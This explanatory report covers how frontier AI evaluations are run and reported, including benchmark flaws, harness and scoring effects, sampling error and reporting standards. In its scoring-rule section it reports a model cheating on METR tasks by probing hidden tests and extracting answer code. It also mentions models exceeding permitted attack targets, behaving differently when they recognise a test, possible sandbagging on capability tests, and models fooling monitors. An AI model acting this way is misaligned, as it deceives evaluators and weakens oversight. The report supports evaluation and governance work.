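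The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because they were hard. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Other problems were too easy, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested had seen at least some of them in training. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including the exact line numbers. Flawed tests therefore lowered scores while memorization raised them, and nobody could say by how much for a particular model.

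OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review that relied heavily on AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share of sound tasks on either count, so they must have passed some broken ones. This was possible partly because some hidden tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

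#### The model and its safeguards

Published test scores don't always specify exactly which model was tested. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public test results and found that Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 on a knowledge test, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8% on the same test. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

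Safeguards can also confuse a comparison. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra never did. If Astra ran with safeguards, they might account for part of the improvement.

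Testing a model with its safeguards off helps estimate what someone could do after stealing it or getting past its protections, while testing with them on helps estimate what an ordinary user could do. Readers need to know which setting produced the score.

#### The harness and elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives one model's results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The results cover two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

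| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses OpenAI's method for condensing long histories. These features affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did, since it scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

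OpenAI had already found the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and the adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Only the Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison, but many news reports compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did this. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over Sol's.

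A shared harness can also be unfair. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran every model with one basic harness instead of the developers' own. This removes one source of variation, but a model may do badly because its developer trained it to work differently, as OpenAI says happened to Sol. The higher score usually matters more for safety decisions, because someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the harness that works best.

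#### The scoring rule

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had trouble scoring Sol because the model often cheated. In one task it used its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. Sol's rate of detected cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

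METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of increasing length and finds where the curve falls to 50%. If the model cheats on several of the longest tasks, that point depends largely on how METR treats those attempts. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

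Each rule has some justification. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task, but it may take considerable skill. The choice of rule also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be far beyond either. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It added that the amount of cheating can depend on the wording of the instructions, so another tester could use the same scoring rule and still get a different result.

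#### The human baseline

A score often means little until the reader knows how well people do on the same test. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be right, because the first figure measures whether people can solve the games at all, and the second is an average score that depends on how many actions each person needed.

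ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, so the baseline is more demanding than the typical person's performance. Astra's 62.7% is therefore well short of what people can do but better than the average tester, if OpenAI's estimate is right and also holds for the unpublished games that Astra played. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, though others can repeat the calculation from the public logs.

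The same issue arises when a developer compares its model with biologists. A model that beats virologists who had all day is much more worrying than one that beats undergraduates who had ten minutes per question, but readers can't tell which happened if the developer reports only that the model beat "experts".

### How much of a difference is luck?

Even if two developers agree on everything above, chance can separate their scores. Suppose each tests its model on 100 tasks. Model A solves 62% and model B solves 68%. B looks better, but another 100 tasks might have produced a different result. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one draw of tasks to another, is

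√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 6-point gap, from about −7 to +19. Because this range includes zero, the results don't establish that B is better, and A could be ahead by several points.

To get an interval that just excludes zero, the developers would need 1.96 standard errors to equal 6 points. If n is the number of tasks each developer uses,

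n = 1.96² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.06² ≈ 480.

A test with 480 tasks each is a bare minimum. If the true gap is 6 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and the test will miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 990 tasks each.

The calculation assumes that both developers draw their tasks at random and independently from the same large pool, and that they use the same harness and scoring rule. It also assumes that each model gets one attempt per task, which either passes or fails. The interval covers only random sampling error, not errors from a broken task or a poor harness.

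#### Using the same tasks

The comparison becomes much more precise if both models attempt the same 100 tasks. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing such results question by question. Suppose both models solve 60 of the tasks and neither solves 30. A alone solves two and B alone solves eight, so the scores are still 62% and 68%. The standard error of the difference is now

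√((0.10 − 0.06²) / 100) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points,

where 0.10 is the share of tasks on which the models differ. The interval narrows to roughly 0 to 12 points. Nobody has run a single extra task, but the uncertainty has fallen by more than half because hard tasks are now hard for both models. To do this, though, the developers have to share a task set and publish or exchange their results for each task, which companies with private tests can't easily do.

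#### Running the test more than once

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. *evalci*, a software library for analysing test results, is meant to deal with this. Its paper, *evalci* (2026), warns that one model's score may vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Even with a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often small enough to be due to chance.

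Repeating a test helps, but developers can easily overstate how much. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions ten times each and treats the results as answers to 1,000 separate questions. With a score of 62%, the standard error appears to be 1.5 points. But if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the repeats add no information, and the true standard error is 4.9 points, more than three times as large. *evalci* reports errors of about this size in practice.

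A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A developer could truthfully report either figure, but the second is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

### How much do testers reveal about their tests?

Readers could allow for many of these differences if testers reported their choices, but they usually don't. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied their software to about 102,000 public results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

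The standard was low, covering only two settings for most tests: the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also covered the harness and the plan and limits of the test, but no agent test included the plan or limits. A result could meet this standard and still be impossible to reproduce, because the standard leaves out details such as the hardware.

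In 180 cases where a model's developer and an outside evaluator had both tested it on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic test settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

These figures describe a shared database, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in a footnote could count as missing. But the gap also appears outside the database. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, summarizes the published tests for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base model. The summary lists 11 capability tests, six of them without a metric, and no safety evaluations.

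#### Who else has tested the model?

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 51.9% of cases. For example, one organisation reported a score of 84.7% for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, while another reported 98.9%.

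The 51.9% comes from only 181 cases, 94 of which exceeded the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also give a figure of 7.2% for model-benchmark pairs that more than one party reported. The two figures aren't equivalent, although Reuel and colleagues call them that. Many of the roughly 900 pairs behind the 7.2% probably have no matching metric, so they count as showing no disagreement. The safest reading is that serious disagreement is common in the few cases where results can be compared.

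Some of that disagreement may be luck, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. If a model could solve 65% of tasks in general, and two organisations tested it on different sets of 100 tasks, their scores would differ by more than five points roughly 40% of the time. The 14-point gap on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, is much harder to explain this way.

A few of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of results as 101,843 in the summary and 101,955 in the main text, and the number of interviews for the project as both 10 and 12. It also lists 555 benchmarks before the researchers removed duplicates and 635 afterwards, which can't be right. These discrepancies don't change the main percentages much.

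Outside testing was more common for safety benchmarks than for most others. For 0.8% of them, only the developer had reported results, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But these benchmarks are public, so anyone with access to a model can run them. That isn't true of the private weapons tests in system cards, which are the ones that determine whether a developer restricts a model.

### Does the test measure the danger?

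A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A driving theory exam can have a precise pass mark and the same questions for everyone, and still be a poor guide to who can brake on ice. Agreement between testers doesn't show that a test is valid, because testers who use the same unsuitable test will all get the same misleading result.

Multiple-choice questions are a common problem in AI evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that models can find shortcuts to the correct answers, which inflates their scores. A model might answer questions about viruses well but be unable to help someone work out why an experiment failed, which is the help that would matter to a person trying to make a weapon. A model could also do badly on the questions and still be useful in the laboratory.

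A benchmark can also miss changes that matter to users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real medical use. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently during it, so even a well-designed test can mislead.

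A common metric would make results comparable, but it would not show that they predict danger. To show that a test of biological knowledge does, researchers would have to compare models' scores with how much those models help people in a laboratory. Such studies are slow and expensive, and nobody can run the full experiment for the worst outcomes.

### How does this affect the law?

A legislature might want to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above, say, 70% on a test of dangerous capabilities. If scores depended on the harness as much as they do on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would score below 70% with one harness and above it with the other. The law would have to specify the harness, as well as the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. Without agreement on these, legislators have relied on other criteria they can define.

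#### Computing power instead of risk

The number of operations used to train a model is attractive as a legal threshold because it doesn't depend on the harness or scoring rule. It also misses a great deal for the same reason, since Astra took the same amount of computing to train whether it scored 17.5% or 99.9%. A reliable score would be a better threshold because it is closer to what legislators care about.

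#### Developers set their own danger thresholds

The laws leave developers to define which capabilities are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found that safety frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what the developer does when a model reaches one. One company's "high" rating is hard to compare with another's.

Even outside experts have to rely on judgement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it trusted none of its three estimates of the model's time horizon. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an official couldn't confirm it by repeating a measurement.

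#### Regulators check procedure

An official can easily check whether a developer published its framework on time or reported an incident within 72 hours, but will find it much harder to check whether the developer was right to call a risk "low". In many older industries, a regulator can test a product against a numerical reliability standard, but Bengio and colleagues say computer scientists can't yet give that kind of assurance about an AI system.

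Enforcement will therefore probably focus on missing and late documents. A developer that runs weak tests may face less risk of penalties, if its paperwork is complete and on time, than one that reports excellent tests late. The state laws also exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and without an agreed method, a developer can defend many choices of harness or scoring rule as reasonable.

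China can set a pass mark for its test because an assessor can read an answer and tell whether it contains forbidden content, but nobody can tell by reading an answer whether a model would make a biological attack more likely.

### Is it too early to fix a metric?

If a legislature had followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and written SWE-Bench Pro into law, the law would have required a test with about 200 broken tasks. OpenAI had withdrawn its advice by July, but major laws usually take years to write and put into effect, so the legislature could hardly have replaced the test in time.

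Even a sound test can soon become useless because it saturates. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and Astra scored 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra has almost no room left to improve.

Developers can also game a fixed test. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks and can get them by training on the answers. If a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities brought restrictions, developers would want a low one. They could get it by using a poor harness, allowing too few attempts, or training the model to do badly on those particular questions. This would be hard to detect, because a model whose capabilities were poorly elicited can look just like a safe one.

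Keeping the questions secret would make some of this harder. It would also keep them out of training data, which is why OpenAI now favours privately written tests. But outsiders can't check a secret test for broken tasks, which the SWE-bench audits suggest may be common. An independent body could hold the questions and replace them regularly, as examination boards do, though it would need access to the models and enough experts to write new questions.

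Standard forms also have risks. Reuel and colleagues worry that readers will mistake complete documentation for a good test, and that one format could crowd out better ones. Berg and colleagues made a similar argument against standardising sustainability ratings.

These objections are strong against writing a particular test or pass mark into a statute, but much weaker against rules on how to report a result. A law requiring developers to state the harness, the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule and a margin of error would still have been useful after both SWE-bench tests failed, because results are subject to sampling error even as models improve.

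Developers can also game evaluations when there is no common metric, because they can write tests that suit them. Shared tests at least make mistakes easier to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its problems were public, but a developer's private weapons evaluation could have just as many broken tasks without anyone outside the company knowing.

Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For evaluations, the sensible compromise is to require full reporting of the method now and leave the choice of tests to a technical body that can replace them quickly. American finance followed a similar path after 1934, when the duty to report came before common accounting rules.

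## What would a standard for reporting evaluations require?

A reporting standard would make developers say what each test is for, how they ran it and what result would have changed their conclusion. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers sets of test questions and tasks in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it could easily extend to cybersecurity. Official bodies are also writing guidance on evaluations, but most of it is about how to run a test well, and companies can ignore it.

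### The six groups of questions in STREAM

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: what danger the test relates to, such as a novice trying to make a known weapon, which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question.
- Test construction and scoring: the number and format of the questions, and who wrote and checked the answers. If the answers are open-ended, the developer also explains who or what graded them and how closely the graders agreed.
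- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
- Performance: the average or best score, a margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baselines: how many people took the same test, their qualifications, and how much time and help they had. A developer without a human comparison explains why and offers another one.
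- Interpretation: the developer's conclusion, what would have reversed it, how the model might improve after release, how long staff had to study the results, and whether they disagreed.

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. At most 23 criteria normally apply to any one test, because the answers are usually graded by either people or a model, not both, and some criteria depend on whether the test has a human baseline. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline needs no graders, so only 20 apply.

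### An invented example

Suppose a developer's system card contains this passage about a model called Heron 2:

> We tested Heron 2 on ChemQuiz, a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. It scored 71%, compared with 64% for Heron 1, and did better than human experts. Together with our other evidence, this suggests that Heron 2 would not meaningfully help anyone make a chemical weapon. We are therefore releasing it with our standard safeguards.

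It reads like many real passages, and it earns 1.5 points out of 20.

| Group | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 0 of 3 | No description of who might misuse the model, no meaning for the score, no sample question |
| Construction and scoring | 0.5 of 3 | Gives the format but not the number of questions or who wrote them |
| Elicitation | 0 of 3 | Doesn't say which version, which safeguards or which prompts |
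| Performance | 0.5 of 3 | Gives a score but no margin of error or number of runs |
| Baselines | 0 of 3 | Mentions experts but not how many, who they were or what they scored |
| Interpretation | 0.5 of 5 | States a conclusion and a decision but not how much this test contributed |

A version that passes would look more like this:

> ChemQuiz helps us assess the risk that someone with at most an undergraduate science degree could use Heron 2 to make a known chemical weapon. That person would need help when laboratory work goes wrong, so the test covers general laboratory troubleshooting. It does not measure practical skill or mention any real weapon. We decided before testing that a score below 50%, the average for chemistry undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. A higher score would only mean that we should test further. One question, typical in subject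 but easier than most, asks why a product melts over a wide range of temperatures instead of at a sharp point. (It is impure.) We used all 200 questions. Each has four options and one right answer, and all count equally. Three of our chemists, all with PhDs, wrote the questions. Two university chemists checked the answers separately, and we dropped any question on which they disagreed. We tested the version released on May 4, which has safety training and a filter on its answers, and a helpful-only copy with neither. We did not try to get past the safeguards because the helpful-only copy refused nothing. We tried six prompts on 20 spare questions and kept the best one: "Reason step by step, then choose one letter." The model had no tools, extra software or special training. It gave one answer per question in each run, with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a temperature of 1. Over five runs, the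 helpful-only copy averaged 71% (95% confidence interval 65% to 77%). The released version averaged 58% (51% to 65%) because it refused 36 questions. We report averages because we want to know what the model usually knows. Twelve chemists with PhDs averaged 66% (60% to 72%) on the same questions, and we report their average so that readers can compare it with the model's. We recruited them through one country's professional society, so they may not be typical. They had eight hours, took about two minutes per question and earned a bonus if they scored above 70%. Unlike the model, they could search the internet, but they could not use AI. ChemQuiz does not rule out a dangerous capability, because the model scored above 50%. We rate the risk as low mainly because of a study in which 60 novices planned a harmless synthesis. Those with Heron 2 got 4 percentage points more of the steps right than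 those with only a search engine. A gap of 20 points would have led us to rate the risk as high and delay the release. We gave both thresholds to a government AI institute before testing. We expect better prompts to add about five points to the ChemQuiz score within six months, as they did for Heron 1, without changing the risk level. Our next model, due early next year, may reach the high level. The safety team had 12 days to study the results before release. One of its seven members wanted a larger study with novices. Two outside experts sided with the majority, and our chief executive knew of the disagreement before approving the release.

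The first version used the ChemQuiz score to reassure readers, but the second shows that the score is not reassuring. The model did about as well as professional chemists, and the developer's case depends on a different study. The claim that the model beat the experts also looks weak, because the two confidence intervals overlap.

The second version is many times longer, which is a drawback in a card that covers dozens of tests. A developer could save some space by describing the model versions, the usual prompts and the overall conclusion once for all its chemistry and biology tests. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template that works this way.

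#### What STREAM does not judge

Full marks would not show that ChemQuiz is a good test, since STREAM covers only the reporting. Questions about melting points may be a poor measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. STREAM also doesn't assess whether 50% was a sensible threshold or whether Heron 2 is safe.

The standard's first version doesn't cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps people do a task. The hypothetical developer relied mainly on such a study and described it in two sentences. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on reporting these studies, and suggest borrowing from clinical trials in the meantime.

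A developer must mention certain problems, such as experts who weren't really trying, only if they occurred, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that a reader often can't tell when a developer has left one out.

### How do real system cards score?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. No test in the Gemini report even partly met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. The highest-scoring test in the Opus report met 11 of 23. One test in the o3 report met 11 of 20, and another met 8 of 22.

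Developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying each other. Reed and colleagues found that, of 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one of the three reports, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusion.

Small omissions could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. The company had used a version in which each question has one right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every right answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.)

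Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption.

All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might mark the same reports differently. They let the companies' safety teams object before publication. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the scores don't show whether developers would follow it. No developer appears to have said publicly that it follows the standard. Reed and colleagues' study is the clearest example of anyone using STREAM to grade real reports.

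### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other proposals have almost the same name but work differently. In EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues, a developer fills in a short summary of all its tests. In Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, software assembles a record from published results.

An EvalCard lists the languages and types of input the developer tested, then gives each test's benchmark, score, metric and prompting method. It has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want a form for challenging a claim and a named team that must reply by published deadlines. Their sample card for OLMo 2, an openly published model, lists nine capability tests and a single safety score of 80.6, with nothing in the metric column. A reader can see at once what is missing, which is harder in a 200-page system card.

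Evaluation Cards break each result down into five levels. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" is recorded with the family of tests (MATH), the source (the company Artificial Analysis), the benchmark (MATH-500), the set of questions (advanced) and the measure (accuracy). If another MATH score came from different questions, the two records would show this.

Reuel and colleagues chose automation because developers haven't widely adopted earlier forms that they had to fill in by hand. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people, runs the public tool, which leaves a cell empty if the developer published nothing for it. Developers can also see what share of the fields their results fill, and the coalition advises treating a low figure as "a backlog, not a verdict".

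Software can collect only what someone has published, so it can't find a test that a developer ran but didn't disclose. A language model also helps write the benchmark descriptions, so they may contain errors despite automatic checks. For the typical benchmark, the documentation was only 10.7% complete.

| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Each chemistry or biology test in detail | All of a model's tests in brief | Published results for thousands of models |
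| Who fills it in | The developer, with help from outside testers | The developer | Software, using public sources |
| Known use | A review of three developers' reports | Three sample cards by researchers | A public website, with results from 30 organisations |

The number of models on the website doesn't measure adoption, since models could be listed without their developers' agreement. These formats could also work together. A developer could describe its weapons tests in the detail STREAM requires, and software could extract the basic settings for comparison.

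### What about models used only inside the company?

All three formats assume that someone publishes a result. California requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list in four parts:

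- Capabilities, including how the model relates to public ones, its scores on a few tests of AI research, and the share of the company's internal computing that such models use.
- Usage, including which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training system an expert reviews.
- Safeguards, including how the company monitors the model and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors.
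- Governance, including what the model may not do, who can use it, and what staff do when it misbehaves.

The list covers any model that does sensitive work, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can also use it. That makes sense because a public model may have far more access to computers and data when the company uses it internally than when customers use it.

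Companies have reasons to resist. Reporting a jump in internal computing could reveal a new model months before release, and competitors might respond by speeding up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving regulators or trusted outsiders the details, sometimes after a delay. They concede that this wouldn't protect a company from embarrassment if an official disliked what it was doing.

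They also propose that developers report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. One benchmark they name is SWE-Bench Pro, in which OpenAI later found about 200 broken tasks. The questions about human review and unsupervised work should stay useful longer, because the answers don't depend on any particular benchmark. An official would learn a lot if the reported time without supervision rose from "minutes" to "days".

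### Who writes the standards?

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a member proposes a standard, a committee of experts drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. A draft usually passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This typically takes about three years. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, whose best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. A company can be certified as following it, but the standard covers how the company organises its work on AI and doesn't set out how to run or report a test for dangerous capabilities.

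In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write most harmonised standards, have a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

#### NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can work faster because it writes its own guidance and doesn't need a vote. It publishes a draft, takes comments and revises the text. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads much of this work. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on testing language models with benchmarks.

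NIST's *New Report* announced AI 800-3, a final publication on statistical methods for such tests. In August, NIST (2026) released another draft, AI 200-2, and asked for comments from both readers and writers of evaluation reports. Consulting both is sensible because a business deciding whether to buy a model may need different information from a researcher trying to repeat a test.

#### The government institutes

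AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026, NAAIMES completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, check automatic grading against human judgement, and record every change to their prompts.

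The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that evaluators take from others. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, what models tend to do, and how much they help people, which make up much of a modern system card. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, the network will turn to agents next. Canada's institute has separately argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods, except dangerous details.

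These official texts aren't independent of each other, because the network's guidance builds on AI 800-2. NIST (2026) had already said in February that an early consensus among the network's members reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The American draft may therefore spread widely without becoming law anywhere.

#### Industry and outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes technical reports on how its members carry out their safety frameworks. One describes how they use outside assessments "where appropriate". These reports are good evidence of what large developers find workable, but the companies can decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

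The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, has its own standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, says in its reports who paid for the work, which versions of the model it could use, and whether its access was good enough. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer can ask it to remove confidential information but not bad results. SecureBio also says whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions, which the American state laws don't require developers to do.

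| Body | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI 800-2, on benchmark tests | Draft, comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST | AI 800-3, on statistics | Published in 2026 |
| NIST | AI 200-2, with comments sought from evaluators and their readers | First draft, August 2026 |
| NAAIMES | Guidance on automated tests | Completed July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC | 42001, on managing AI | Published December 2023 |
| CEN-CENELEC | Quality management for high-risk AI | Draft, public comment from October 2025 |
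| Frontier Model Forum | Report on outside assessments | Published |
| AI Evaluator Forum | AEF-1, for outside testers | In use at SecureBio |

The network's July guidance still linked to the first draft of AI 800-2, four months after the comment period closed. None of these texts sets out a form that every developer must use to report a dangerous-capability test.

### Why did the EU postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

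The European Union's AI Act is an example of a law that depends on unfinished standards. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people for loans, require, among other things, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards were supposed to explain what that means in practice.

In 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas by April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a standard skip its final vote if it did well in an earlier one, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. But the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards and perhaps redo the work when they appeared.

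An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the date by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for systems such as recruitment software. It delayed the date by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The law gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. National authorities were also late in setting up the bodies needed to supervise the rules.

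The postponement doesn't affect the duties of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as providers of general-purpose models. They can follow the code of practice, which independent experts drafted in under a year with comments from about a thousand participants. JTC 21's process was slower, but it had to satisfy national delegations across Europe, and a harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of compliance that the code doesn't. Still, the code's faster process meant developers had something to follow when their duties began.

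### Fixed fields or flexible ones?

Fixed fields make reports easier to compare and omissions obvious. If OpenAI and SecureBio had both filled in a field for "one right answer or several", readers would have seen at once that their virology scores came from different tests. A developer can satisfy a vague question, such as whether a report describes how the developer made a test, with a paragraph that contains almost no information. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately replaced such questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently checked the answers.

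Reuel and colleagues instead made their format "permissive", because a half-filled record is still useful and a demanding form might put developers off. A fixed form can also suit one kind of test and not another. A field such as "number of questions" is of little use when the test has an agent spend three days on one project.

Part of this dispute comes from confusing what a developer reports with what it does. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators score every model's answers in the same way, but says that using the same prompt for every model can be a mistake when the aim is to find out what each can do. A reporting standard can allow for this by requiring every developer to state its prompt without requiring them all to use the same one.

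Evaluation methods change, so a reporting form written for today's tests may leave out what matters in two years. One answer is to publish the standard in numbered versions, as CONSORT's editors do for reports of clinical trials. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard version 1 and expect to revise it.

But new versions of a standard make results harder to compare over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, so nobody can say exactly how much of that year's fall in scores reflected a decline in transparency. A reporting standard could avoid this by requiring the same few core items in every version, including the model version, the safeguards, the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule and the margin of error. Separate sections for agents or laboratory studies could change more often. Each system card would state which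 version of the standard it followed, and for the first few months after a change, developers could report their main results under both the old and new versions.

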